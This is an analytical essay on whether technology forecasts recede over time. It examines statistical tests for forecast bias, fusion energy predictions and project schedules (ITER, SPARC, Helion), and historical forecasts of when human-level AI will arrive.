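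Later studies have found correlations of both signs. *Analyzing Fixed-event Forecast Revisions* (Franses, Chang and McAleer, 2011) lists an average β of 0.396 for US forecasts of the corn harvest and −0.414 for British GDP forecasts. Economists usually interpret a positive β as slow reaction to news and a negative one as overreaction. But forecasters mix statistical models with intuition, and Franses and colleagues show that different mixtures can produce the same β, so even a clear violation doesn't reveal what the forecasters did wrong.

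The test has a worse problem when the technology hasn't arrived. The forecaster at the start of this section revised the date by +1 every year, which gives an α of 1 if β is zero. The test would find bias because the record doesn't yet include the revision of −29 when the technology arrives. Researchers would need records for many technologies, each followed until it arrived. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) proposed pooling different events when each has only a few forecasts, but pooling fusion, quantum computing and AGI wouldn't help much, since none of the three has had its final revision.

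### Testing whether beliefs move too much

Augenblick and Rabin (2021) compare the movement in a forecaster's probability p with the reduction in the forecaster's uncertainty. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For an unbiased forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

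For example, the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses is 1/4 at first, so the uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the chance rises to 1/2 and then goes to 1 or 0, for a total movement of (1/4)² + (1/2)² = 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the chance falls to 0 and stays there, for a total movement of (1/4)² = 1/16. These two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

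A forecast that keeps changing without becoming more certain moves too much. Augenblick and Rabin tested for this among more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found about 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified.

A single record can fail this test only if the movement is very large. If a forecaster starts at 50% and the question eventually resolves, rejecting unbiasedness at the usual 5% level requires total movement above 2.69, which would take eleven swings of 50 percentage points. Too little movement in a single record is never enough to reject unbiasedness. With a hazard rate of 1/30, the expected movement in the probability of arrival by year 30 is 0.63 × 0.37, or about 0.23. But if the technology doesn't arrive by then, the yearly changes are so small that total movement is only about 0.014. This would happen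 with 37% of such technologies, so a forecaster can look stubborn without having made a mistake.

To test many records together, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3. Someone who changes a probability by ten percentage points every year adds 0.01 a year, so reaching 3 would take 300 such forecaster-years. Asking 300 people about fusion for one year would not work, because the test needs independent records and they all react to the same news.

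The test also needs forecasters to state probabilities, and most older technology forecasts give only a date. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, without information about the spread, any sequence of expected values could come from an unbiased forecaster. For example, a mean date that jumps between 2040 and 2060 every year might be reasonable for someone who sees a small chance that the technology will arrive many thousands of years from now.

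Counting missed dates doesn't help much either. At a constant hazard rate of 1/30 per year, the median arrival date is always 21 years ahead. Suppose an unbiased forecaster gives a new median each time the old one passes. The forecaster has a 1 in 8 chance of missing the first three dates, which takes 62 years. The chance of missing every date so far falls below 5% only with the fifth miss, after 104 years.

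### The technologies nobody jokes about any more

People notice that a forecast has stayed at 30 years only if the technology has not arrived. Of 1,000 technologies with a constant hazard rate of 1/30 per year, about 865 arrive within 60 years. Forecasters of the other 135 will have said "30 years" for six decades, and their forecasts will look like failures, even though the forecasts for all 1,000 were right on average.

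Turchi's example of a technology that left this group is electric rocket propulsion. People used to tell the same joke about it, with the same 30 years, but hundreds of spacecraft now use it. He thinks frequent, quick rounds of building and testing helped, and worries that fusion experiments are too large and expensive for that. So luck is probably not the only difference between the technologies that arrived and those that didn't. If hazard rates vary, the hard technologies will be over-represented among those that haven't arrived. A fair test of forecasters would start with a list of technologies made before anybody knew which would succeed, and follow all of them.

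### Forecasters who never change their model

This does not excuse every forecaster whose date keeps moving back. A physicist can say in advance that a surviving promethium atom will always have the same average time left, and can check the hazard rate against huge numbers of other atoms. If the physicist had instead predicted decay in a particular year, and kept moving the year back without changing the theory, that would be a bad sign for the theory. Many fusion forecasts were more like this. They gave a date and a plan, and when the date passed, the forecaster needed to explain what was wrong with the plan.

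The expected date slope also depends on whether the technology could have arrived yet. A commercial fusion plant takes years to design and build, so for most of the period since Post's 1971 forecast, the chance that one would open within the next twelve months was practically zero. When h is zero, the date slope should be zero. Suppose that in 2000 a forecaster gives no chance of arrival before 2010 and a constant hazard rate of 1/20 from then on. The mean date is 2030, and without news it should still be 2030 in 2010. If the forecaster says 2040 by then, either there was bad news or they have restarted the ten-year period with no chance of arrival. One piece of bad news doesn't show bias, but good and bad news should balance on average, so a date that recedes for decades before arrival was possible is much better evidence of bias than a date that recedes under a constant hazard rate.

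Even where a constant hazard rate was a sensible assumption, the forecaster should have become less sure of the rate as years passed without the technology arriving. At 1/30 a year, the chance of waiting 60 years without an arrival is 13.5%, and the chance of waiting 90 is 5%. After waits that long, only someone who was almost certain of the rate at the beginning should still be using it. Everyone else should have lowered it along the way, which would have lengthened their forecasts beyond 30 years.

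## Published statements about fusion and human-level AI

In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha presided over the United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy in Geneva. In his opening address, as quoted by the Indian think tank Gateway House, he predicted that "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner" within two decades. The forecast date is therefore 1975, and the horizon is 20 years. Scientific American listed the prediction among the major surprises of the conference.

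According to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, somebody at the next conference asked Bhabha how much longer the work would take, and he answered, "Twenty minus two." If the anecdote is true, his predicted date stayed the same while the horizon shrank, which is a date slope of 0. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, says the prediction came true "in some sense", because by 1975 tokamaks had confined a plasma at about ten million degrees and produced neutrons. They had not produced any useful energy, so whether he was right depends on what counts as a method.

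In January 1958 British physicists announced results from ZETA, a ring-shaped fusion machine at the Harwell laboratory. Pease (2008) writes in *The story of 'Britain's Sputnik'* that most newspapers promised electricity from the hydrogen in seawater within 20 years. But the neutrons that had caused the excitement did not come from the kind of fusion the physicists wanted, as ITER's *The "doughnut method" and the Perhapstron* explains.

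Officials were more careful than the newspapers. The Press (1958) of New Zealand reported that, two weeks before the ZETA announcement, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said a practical fusion plant was "years and years" away. The minister R. A. Butler told Parliament that the remaining work was "of uncertain duration" (Hansard, *Controlled thermonuclear reactions*). In May the Prime Minister said only that it might take many years (Hansard, 1958).

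The Atomic Energy Commission was still cautious about fusion in June 1966. The policy paper it sent Congress that month, republished by Bishop, Dean and Post (2011) in *AEC Policy and Action Paper on Controlled Thermonuclear Research*, likened fusion to basic physics, where nobody can predict the outcome of research in detail. By then physicists had given up on toroidal pinches, the type of machine ZETA was, because they were hopelessly unstable. Pinches had once made up a large part of the world's fusion effort.

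Richard Post, who helped write that paper, was bolder five years later. In *Fusion*, Post (1971) called his predictions "those of an optimist, but I hope not those of a fool". He drew on new results from the Soviet T-3 tokamak, which had held a plasma at about 10 million degrees for about 10 milliseconds, roughly a third of the time that theory allowed. A reactor running continuously would need up to about a second at ten times the temperature. For his timetable, Post assumed that the next five years of research would go well and that budgets would grow. According to Paz-Soldan, fusion research did receive a lot of money in the 1970s, yet there was no fusion power in the 1980s, so a lack of money is a weaker excuse for this forecast than for later ones.

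Adding David Rose's estimate of 1968 gives four dated statements.

| Year | Forecaster | What would happen | Forecast date | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Bhabha | A method for controlled fusion | 1975 | 20 years |
| 1958 | British newspapers | Electricity from fusion | 1978 | 20 years |
| 1968 | Rose | Power on the grid | 1998 | 30 years |
| 1971 | Post | Commercial use in full swing | 1990 | 19 years |

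A least-squares line through these statements has a date slope of 1.24, slightly above the slope of 1 implied by the joke about a constant horizon. The exact figure means little, because the milestones differ and leaving out one statement at a time gives slopes from 0.93 to 1.83. The table also leaves out everyone who declined to name a year, since a forecast of "years and years" can't be plotted. This excludes Strauss and Butler, who were more cautious than the newspapers.

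### Forty-five texts about fusion

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, made a much larger collection. They searched three academic databases for terms such as "fusion power" combined with phrases such as "years away" and "always years", and followed up references. They kept 45 texts dating from 1986 to 2022, including journal papers, technical reports, books and magazine articles.

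The researchers recorded the forecast number of years until fusion from each text, using the midpoint if the text gave a range. If it was unclear whether a text meant a demonstration plant or a commercial one, they decided from the context. Some texts gave more than one number, and the list has 49 forecasts in total. They then fitted a line to the horizons for each kind of plant.

The paper contradicts itself about which slope is steeper, naming the first plant on the grid in one sentence and the commercial plant in the next. Its table of regression results and a refit of the published list both show that the commercial plant has the steeper slope. Adding 1 to a horizon slope gives the date slope.

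| | Demonstration plant | Commercial plant |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 23 | 26 |
| Horizon slope | −0.25 | −0.43 |
| Date slope | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 95% range for the date slope | 0.34 to 1.15 | −0.06 to 1.19 |

The wait for a commercial plant shrank by about 4.3 years per decade, while its predicted date receded by 5.7. For the demonstration plant, the wait shrank by 2.5 years per decade and the date receded by 7.5. The forecasts are so scattered that neither trend differs reliably from the constant wait in the joke. If the true wait had never changed, chance would still produce a trend at least this large, in either direction, about 21% of the time for the demonstration plant and 17% for the commercial one. Both ranges in the table include 1, the slope for a constant wait, and the range for the commercial plant just includes 0, the slope for a fixed date.

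Takeda and his co-authors therefore rely on two curves. They describe both as cubic, but the one for the demonstration plant is quadratic, so it can bend only once. The four horizons in their conclusion come from this quadratic, and counting back from 2023 converts them into forecast dates.

| Year | Horizon | Forecast date | Date slope since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 | 2012 | – |
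| 2003 | 28.3 | 2031 | 1.9 |
| 2013 | 27.8 | 2041 | 0.95 |
| 2023 | 17.8 | 2041 | 0 |

(The values actually fit the curve in 1992, 2002, 2012 and 2022, which makes each forecast date a year earlier and leaves the slopes alone.)

On this curve, forecasters in the 1990s pushed back the date of the demonstration plant by almost two years for every year that passed. In the following decade the horizon stayed almost constant at just under 30 years, as in the joke. The forecast date then stood still for the last decade, which accounts for nearly all of the 10.5-year improvement that Takeda pointed to. A demonstration plant had almost no chance of opening in any of these years, so only news should have moved the date.

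### Whether the list refutes the joke

Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke is "proven wrong, technically speaking". They point out that the curves explain much more of the variation than the lines do, 34% against 7% for the demonstration plant and 45% against 8% for the commercial one. This comparison proves little, because a quadratic or cubic curve always fits at least as well as a straight line, which is a special case of it. A fairer test is whether the curve fits better than the extra terms would by luck, and it does. If the texts are independent, chance would produce so large an improvement about 1% of the time for the demonstration plant and 0.3% for the commercial one.

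However, the bend in the demonstration curve depends on the only one of the 23 forecasts made before 2000, a 1989 report that says "Fusion energy was 10 or 20 years away". The past tense suggests that its author was recalling an old promise. Without this forecast, a curve no longer fits detectably better than a line, and the line becomes steeper, with a statistically significant horizon slope of −0.57 and a date slope of 0.43. The evidence that the wait has shrunk since 2000 is therefore stronger than the paper's own line suggests, while almost no evidence remains for this milestone that the wait grew during the 1990s. The early growth looks more solid for the commercial plant, which has six forecasts from before 2000, rising from around 30 years to 50.

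The fits are a poor guide to the real date. Extended forwards, the line through all 23 demonstration forecasts reaches zero years in about 2105, or in about 2056 if the 1989 text is left out. The quadratic reaches zero in 2031 and, extended backwards, also in 1981.

Another problem is that many of the 45 texts do not really make a forecast. At least a dozen only quote the joke. One of these, a 2011 book written to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away, is listed as a forecast of 50 years. Takeda's own 2018 book chapter mentions the "longstanding quip" and is listed as a forecast of 30. The researchers defend this by arguing that authors choose what to quote, so the number reflects their mood. That seems generous, particularly since the search terms included "always" and "years away", which are likely to turn up texts that quote the joke.

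Eleven of the quotations are in the commercial list, but they did not cause the apparent progress. Removing them steepens the horizon slope from −0.43 to −0.60, though with only 15 forecasts left this could still easily be chance. The number of years in the joke has also fallen in these texts, from 50 between 1996 and 2011 to 40 in 2014 and 2015 and 30 from 2018.

Some entries have other faults. McCracken and Stott's book *Fusion: The Energy of the Universe* appears twice, in its 2005 and 2012 editions, each with the statement that a plant could put electricity into the grid within 30 years. Repeating that sentence in the new edition moved the forecast date from 2035 to 2042, a slope of exactly 1. Another entry counts a 2020 article as forecasting a demonstration plant in 15 years. The article forecast that a burning plasma, a physics result that doesn't require a generator, would be achieved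 in 2035 at the earliest.

The people making the forecasts also changed. Several of the shortest horizons come from 2022 and are targets set by private fusion companies, and few such companies existed when the list begins. The researchers say they cannot tell whether private firms sped up progress or benefited from optimism that was already growing, and they acknowledge that their search was not systematic. According to Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?*, Takeda co-founded the fusion company he works for, Kyoto Fusioneering. He has also polled 4,000 members of the Japanese public on when fusion will first produce electricity, and the most common answer, chosen by 27%, was "within 10 years".

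The joke is still a fair description of the 2000s. The horizon has probably shrunk since then, but the list is only weak evidence that the predicted date has become earlier.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

A similar collection of predictions about AI goes back further, to 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter gathered its 257 predictions for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Armstrong and Sotala analysed them in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). Many were philosophical arguments, for example that computers can't think because they have no bodies. Only 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

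Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% probability if there was one, and the median answer if the source was a survey. He did not adjust dates for machines weaker or stronger than human-level AI, because there were about as many of one kind as the other. He had to interpret phrases such as "within thirty years", which can mean either a range whose midpoint is 15 years away or an end date 30 years away.

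The predicted dates vary widely, and experts often differ by fifty years. Even so, many predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, including 21 of the 62 that the paper labels "expert" (34%) and 13 of the 33 it labels "non-expert" (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 had similar horizons.

Armstrong and Sotala expected AI forecasts to be poor before they counted any. Experts do well at repeated tasks with quick feedback, and nobody gets feedback on the arrival of human-level AI. They also separate progress by "grind" from progress by "insight". People can forecast grind, such as steady improvements in computer chips, fairly well, but they can't predict when somebody will have a new idea, just as mathematicians rarely predict when a famous problem will be solved. Many forecasters extended the growth of computing power until it matched the brain, without arguing that computing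 power was all that was missing.

In *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong (2012) drew a harsher conclusion from the similarity between old and new predictions. He argued that if recent experts were well informed and unbiased, it would be extraordinarily unlikely for them to produce the same spread of horizons as their mistaken predecessors. But unbiased forecasters who all assumed the same constant hazard rate would also produce the same spread. Armstrong's argument works better against people who claimed to see AI approaching, since their horizons should have become shorter. Fifteen failed predictions are also too few to show that two distributions match.

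### The mistake about experts

People have often cited the paper for its finding that experts predicted no better than amateurs, or at least made the same predictions. The finding probably came from a misread spreadsheet. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. One column recorded how each person had reached their prediction, and one possible entry was "expert authority", meaning an appeal to expert intuition without further reasons. That label was on 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts. Sotala agreed that the label had probably been mistaken for a record of who was an expert.

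An AI researcher who gave an argument for a date therefore counted as a non-expert, and someone outside the field who relied on experts could count as an expert. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter, for example, was in the amateur group. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others were in both groups because they had given reasons on one occasion but not on another. AI Impacts thought only about 10 of the 95 labels were obviously wrong, so the groups still partly reflected expertise, but not closely enough to support the conclusion.

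Armstrong then redid the analysis with four groups that AI Impacts had drawn up by occupation, on an edited version of the data.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

In the table, futurists and people who were trying to build general AI expected it soonest, while other AI researchers were more doubtful. Armstrong still saw a preference for forecasts of 10 to 25 years in every group except "others", but warned that the data were very sparse. The table doesn't show which group was right. People who work on AGI may know more about it, or they may have chosen the work because they were already optimistic.

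### A cluster is not a constant horizon

Many AI forecasts fall 15 to 25 years ahead, but this cluster could appear even if the horizon were shrinking, rather than staying constant as in the fusion joke. The cluster pools forecasts from all years, so it doesn't show how they changed from year to year. Suppose that one person a year forecast AI between 2000 and 2010, and all eleven named 2025. Their horizons would shrink from 25 years to 15, all within the cluster, while the predicted date stayed the same, giving a slope of 0.

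The median horizon can also stay constant when most forecasts fall outside the cluster. Suppose that every year for half a century, one person says 5 years, another says 20 and a third says 100. Only a third of the forecasts fall in the cluster, but the median horizon is always 20 years and the date slope is 1.

Wang and Potter's data could hide the first pattern, because most of the predictions date from a single twenty-year period. A reader of Armstrong's post redrew his graph with diagonal lines marking equal arrival dates. The early forecasts seemed to cluster around 2000 and a later group around the 2020s and 2030s, with hardly any predictions made between about 1978 and 1994. That would mean two generations of forecasters each had a roughly fixed date. Another reader objected that clusters found by eye in so few points are unreliable.

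A better test compares each prediction's horizon with the year it was made. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* does this for 65 predictions. To get this set, AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey summaries and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, among other things, and added some predictions that Wang and Potter had missed. It also read the statements differently from Armstrong, recording the earliest year by which a person implied that AI was more likely than not, so "AI will come within about 100 years" counts as 100 years, not 50. The median of these years was 2037, compared with 2030 for Armstrong's reading.

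The correlation between the year of a prediction and its horizon was 0.13. It would be negative if the forecast date stayed fixed and zero if the horizon stayed constant. The small positive value suggests that predicted dates moved later by slightly more than one year per calendar year, but chance alone would produce a correlation this large about three times in ten. The correlation is also a weak test when forecasts range from 20 years to several centuries, because a few extreme answers can hide a trend in the rest.

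Forecast horizons were also nearly the same for predictions made before 2000 and for later ones, and chance could easily explain any difference. The median predicted arrival year was 2024 in the earlier group and 2042 in the later one. The exception is six predictions from before 1980, which all had horizons shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If half of all predictions are below the median, six out of six would be below it only 1.6% of the time. So the pioneers of AI were probably more optimistic than their successors, and the horizon grew before it levelled off.

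The average horizon grew partly because later sceptics were more willing to give dates. Armstrong found no horizon longer than fifty years from before the 1990s. In the early decades, many sceptics said that AI was impossible, which could not be plotted on the graph, whereas later sceptics were more likely to say "in a century or two". This change would have raised the average even if sceptics as a group had become slightly less sceptical.

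The mix of forecasters also changed. The later predictions include 13 from AGI researchers, with a median of 2033, and the earlier ones include none. The median for other AI researchers moved from 1988 to 2051, while the median for futurists moved from 2031 to 2030. Each median comes from only six to sixteen people, and several of the early AI researchers wrote decades before the early futurists. Still, a roughly constant overall horizon could be the average of much more cautious forecasts from AI researchers, nearly unchanged dates from futurists and optimistic forecasts from the newly included AGI researchers.

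People with something exciting to announce are also more likely to make public statements. AI Impacts compared public statements with seven early surveys and interview series of similar groups. The survey answers were 7 to 23 years later in three cases and about the same in the other four. Such selection makes all the dates too early, but it changes the slope only if it gets stronger or weaker over time, which could well happen if optimists speak up mainly when a field is fashionable.

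Subject to these reservations, the AI statements up to 2012 seem to fit the joke that fusion is always the same number of years away better than the fusion statements do. They show no sign that the forecast horizon was shrinking, let alone that the predicted date was getting earlier, so any later shortening of AGI forecasts departed from the earlier pattern.

### Predictions timed to the predictor's own life

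One proposed explanation for the record is that people expect wonderful technologies to arrive just in time for themselves. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007, after Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, and the writer Joel Garreau. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Maes collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and compared each date with the year the predictor would turn seventy. The two reportedly matched every time. Kelly heard this from Rodney Brooks, and nobody kept the data.

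The law would produce a constant horizon even if no forecaster changed their date. A fifty-year-old in 1970 who expects to live to eighty would predict 2000, and might never revise it. A fifty-year-old in 2000 with the same life expectancy would predict 2030. Each forecaster has a date slope of 0, but a database that records both has a slope of 1. Individuals do sometimes keep to a date. Kurzweil said one of his "key (and consistent) predictions" was that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test by conversing like a human. Bhabha also kept to his date when he said "twenty minus two".

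Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy. Under the law, the predicted date for AI should fall near the predictor's expected year of death. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) fell within five years of it. If the differences between the two dates had been spread evenly over sixty years, 17% would have done so, so any effect is small. An earlier count of 37 predictions found 6 (16%) within five years.

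AI Impacts used a simpler check, the correlation between predictors' ages and their forecast horizons. Under the law, older people should give much shorter horizons because they have less time left to live, but the correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero. AI Impacts suggests the law might still apply to predictions about copying minds, since that would save the predictor from death more directly than human-level AI would.

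The other common explanation is that predictors choose 15 to 25 years because it puts AI close enough for their work to matter, but far enough away that they will have retired before anyone can check. The lack of a link between predictors' ages and their forecasts also counts against this explanation, though less strongly. A thirty-year-old who says "20 years" will still be working when the date comes, unlike a sixty-year-old.

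## Project schedules and company roadmaps in fusion and quantum computing

Unlike Bhabha and the newspapers of 1958, the people who write project schedules have to build what they predict. They have a budget and parts to order, and they have to explain missed dates to their funders. They know more than most forecasters about the work ahead, but they also have reasons to name an early date, because a distant one rarely attracts money. The fusion start-up Helion raised $500 million in 2021, with another $1.7 billion available if it reached key milestones, according to Helion (2021).

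A schedule date is a target, and the organization that sets it seldom states the probability of meeting it. NASA is an exception, usually setting launch dates that it gives a 70% chance of being met. A manager who sets dates with a 30% chance of being met will miss most of them, even if that estimate is accurate. Still, successive schedules come from the same organization and cover the same machine, so a change in respondents can't explain why the date moves.

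### ITER

ITER has had three full baselines, which are its official plans for scope, cost and schedule.

| Baseline | First plasma | Deuterium–tritium operation |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | Replaced by "start of research operation", 2034 | 2039 |

ITER's first plasma was nine years away in both 2010 and 2016, and the milestone that replaced it was ten years away in 2024. The least-squares date slope is 1.07, close to the slope of 1 that the joke's constant horizon would give. For deuterium–tritium operation, the horizon went from 17 years to 19 and then to 15, and the slope is 0.84. Each slope is fitted to three points, so it only summarises the table. World Nuclear News' *ITER delays revision of project's timeline* gives 2018 as the original date for first plasma, from a plan earlier than these three.

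The last row of the table uses a different milestone. In the 2016 plan, first plasma was a brief test at a current of 100 kiloamperes, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline*. ITER's director-general, Barabaschi (2024), described it in *The ITER Project* as having "minimal scientific value", with four more stages of assembly to follow. The 2034 milestone is the start of 27 months of research on a much more complete machine, which is meant to reach 15 million amperes, 150 times the current planned for first plasma. ITER says that the two baselines cannot be directly compared. That is fair, but it also lets the project avoid reporting a nine-year delay.

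The milestones that kept their meaning moved much less. ITER (2024) moved full magnetic energy, when the magnets run at full strength, from 2033 to 2036. Fusion with deuterium alone stayed at about 2035. The revision's date slope is therefore 1.1 for the start of operation, 0.5 for deuterium–tritium, 0.4 for full magnetic energy and about 0 for deuterium-only fusion.

ITER's official dates did not change between 2016 and 2024, so in late 2023 first plasma was still officially two years away. Organisations replace a baseline only when they have to, so official dates stay fixed for long periods and then jump. In the annual report for 2023, the chair of ITER's council wrote that the 2016 baseline was "no longer workable". The project had planned to announce new dates in the first half of 2023 but did not present them until June 2024.

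Most of the reasons given for ITER's delay concern building the machine. Becoulet, one of ITER's senior managers, listed late deliveries, poor quality, trouble with the regulator, the pandemic and "unrealistic plans". Nuclear Engineering International adds that keeping the early test would have meant running a machine with known defects. The unrealistic plans were a forecasting error, unlike the pandemic, which was bad luck.

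### SPARC

Commonwealth Fusion Systems began revising its dates much more recently. In late 2021 it expected SPARC to run and produce net fusion energy in 2025.

| Stated in | First plasma | Net fusion energy |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Late 2024 | 2026 | 2027 |
| January 2026 | 2027 | – |
| August 2026 | "In coming months" | No year given |

The January date comes from Fortune (2026). The expected date of first plasma slipped two years over about four years, a date slope of 0.5. The wait shrank from about four years to about one, as expected for a machine that is now mostly built. Fusion Energy Base's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises $1 billion* reports that the chief executive expects construction to end in early to mid 2027.

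First plasma is a modest goal. In *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, Shankland (2026), who writes for the company, calls it a training-wheels mode, after which the operators will gradually run stronger pulses. He argues that SPARC should comfortably reach net energy because it is designed to produce ten times as much energy as goes in to sustain the reaction. Comparing only the first-plasma dates would miss that the company's account no longer gives a year for net energy, the more important milestone.

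Commonwealth Fusion Systems has hardly changed its date for ARC, the power plant planned to follow SPARC. When the company started in 2018, its founders and MIT spoke of putting fusion power on the grid within 15 years, or by 2033. In June 2026 the company still said the early 2030s, so the date slope is close to 0. But SPARC has to work first, and it has slipped by at least two years. Either the original plan had slack between the two machines, or the company now allows less time to learn from SPARC before finishing ARC.

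### Helion

Helion plans to generate electricity without a steam turbine. Its machines fire two rings of plasma into each other and squeeze them with magnets, and the company aims to recover electricity directly as the plasma pushes back against the magnetic field. Its latest prototype is Polaris, and its first power plant, Orion, is under construction in Washington state.

| Stated in | What would happen | Date |
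|---|---|---|
| 2014 | A reactor that breaks even | 2017 |
| 2021 | Net electricity from Polaris | 2024 |
| 2023 | Orion opens | 2028 |
| 2023 | Orion supplies Microsoft with 50 megawatts | 2029 |
| 2026 | Orion begins "initial operations" | 2028 |
| 2026 | Orion reaches full power | 2029 or 2030 at the earliest |

The 2014 promise came from Y Combinator, which was investing in Helion. Breaking even and producing net electricity are nearly the same milestone, and it was three years away in both the 2014 and 2021 forecasts, so the date slope between those years is exactly 1. One of Helion's early investors was a little more cautious in Xconomy's *How to Fund an Atomic Startup*, allowing three to five years for a first rough product after an initial year of tests.

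Helion changed the milestone after 2024 passed. In January 2025 it said that Polaris would demonstrate "the first electricity produced from fusion", without mentioning net electricity. A machine could meet the new milestone while consuming far more electricity than it produced. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reports the company's explanation that "net electricity" was poorly defined and caused confusion. He points out that the term is common in the industry and plainly means more electricity out than in. As of mid-2026 Helion had published no results showing that Polaris had produced net electricity, according to Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline*.

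Orion's opening date has not moved so far (a slope of 0), but what Helion expects to achieve by then has become less clear. *Startup begins work on major US fusion power plant* (Behr and Marshall, 2025) reported that Helion said in July 2025 it was on track to deliver electricity within three years. In 2026 the company removed from its website the prediction that Orion would produce electricity by 2028. A Helion director told a conference that the contract with Microsoft requires the plant to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028. Neuhauser could not establish whether that includes supplying any power.

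The penalties in Helion's contract should discourage overly optimistic dates, but they also give the company a reason to keep 2028 as its official date for as long as possible. In April 2026 its chief executive, David Kirtley, told The Spokesman-Review that the company was on track, but added, "I worry about it" (*Microsoft AI demands more power. Can a WA fusion company supply it?*). Helion had not yet constructed the building for the plant. Polaris had reached 150 million degrees, and the company says commercial operation needs 250 to 300 million.

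Project schedules and company roadmaps don't show what informed outsiders believed. In 2021, when Helion promised net electricity by 2024, Troy Carter's report for the US Department of Energy set a target of 2040 for the first fusion pilot plant. Carter now thinks the 2030s are feasible. John Slough, whose research helped lead to Helion, says its method of slamming plasmas together makes them lose their magnetic confinement too fast. Kirtley answers that Slough uses dated models and that the pulses end before many of the instabilities can grow. Helion publishes too little data for outsiders to settle the argument easily, so its dates deserve less weight.

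### What fusion companies tell their trade association

The Fusion Industry Association has asked private companies every year since 2021 when they expect fusion power on the grid. In the first survey, most said the 2030s (Banks, 2021, *Fusion industry predicts electricity generation by the 2030s*). In 2025, over half of 53 companies said the early 2030s, and over three-quarters said by the end of that decade (Jones, 2025, *Fusion energy expected in early 2030s indicates survey*). In 2026, about 70% of 56 companies still expected commercial electricity by the 2030s (Physics World, 2026, *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn*).

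The fall from over 75% to 70% probably doesn't mean that companies changed their minds. The number of companies barely changed, from about 40 of 53 to about 39 of 56. The Nuclear Industry Association's *Fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn* (2026) reports that six companies joined the survey that year and three left. Newcomers with later dates could account for the whole difference.

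The answer "the 2030s" is also too coarse to show much. A company that said 2031 in 2021 and 2039 in 2026 would have a date slope of 1.6, but both answers would count as the 2030s. The Fusion Industry Association's *2025 Global Fusion Industry Report* (2025) says that fusion is no longer a dream "perennially deferred" to 20 years from now. Five years of surveys are consistent with that, but confirming it would require the companies to publish their answers by year and the association to follow the same companies over time. Companies that run out of money stop answering, which removes some of the worst forecasts from later surveys.

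### The 1976 plan and the funding defence

Fusion researchers often reply that they never promised a date without a budget. Their best evidence is a 1976 plan from the US Energy Research and Development Administration, which set out five levels of effort for magnetic fusion and what each was expected to achieve.

| Level of effort | Demonstration plant |
|---|---|
| Maximum effective effort | 1990 |
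| Accelerated | 1993 |
| Aggressive | 1998 |
| Moderate | 2005 |
| Level funding | No date |

Fusion supporters have widely copied a chart based on the plan, in which the lowest budget line is labelled "fusion never". Congress did not sustain any of the four higher budgets, and in the 1980s actual spending fell below even the lowest line. Paz-Soldan calls the funding of those decades "sub-critical". Carlos Romero Talamás, who runs a fusion start-up, told Gizmodo that optimistic dates had always depended on adequate, sustained funding. He said that when funding was low, many colleagues moved to other fields and never came back, so the field lost practical experience with each cut.

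A conditional forecast works like a bet that is off if the condition fails. Suppose somebody in 1976 gave a 70% chance of a plant by 1998 with the aggressive budget, a 5% chance without it, and a 20% chance that Congress would pay. Their overall chance of a plant by 1998 is

0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 5% = 18%

Congress did not provide the money, and no plant was built. The 5% and 20% forecasts can be scored, and both look good, but the 70% forecast cannot, because nobody can know what would have happened with the funding. If the same person had told a newspaper "fusion by 1998" without mentioning the budget, its readers would have been right to count the forecast as a miss.

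Under this rule, the 1976 plan has not failed, because four of its five forecasts are void and the fifth, that no plant would be in sight at level funding, has been correct so far. But that forecast would also have been correct if fusion were much harder than the planners thought, so it is not evidence that more money would have produced a plant by 1990.

The defence also implies something about the date slope. Suppose a plant needs 20 more years of full funding, progress is proportional to money, and each year brings a fraction *f* of the full budget. After one year, the remaining work is 20 − *f* funded years. A forecaster who always assumes that full funding is about to start will therefore have

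date slope = 1 − *f*

With a quarter of the money, the slope is 0.75. A slope of 1 requires no progress, which is possible if small budgets pay for salaries and upkeep but never for the next machine. Paz-Soldan seems to mean something like this by "sub-critical". But a forecaster who expected the quarter budget to continue would have said 80 years from the start, and that date would not have moved. A forecaster who still assumes full funding after a decade of cuts is misjudging politics, and that should count as a forecasting error.

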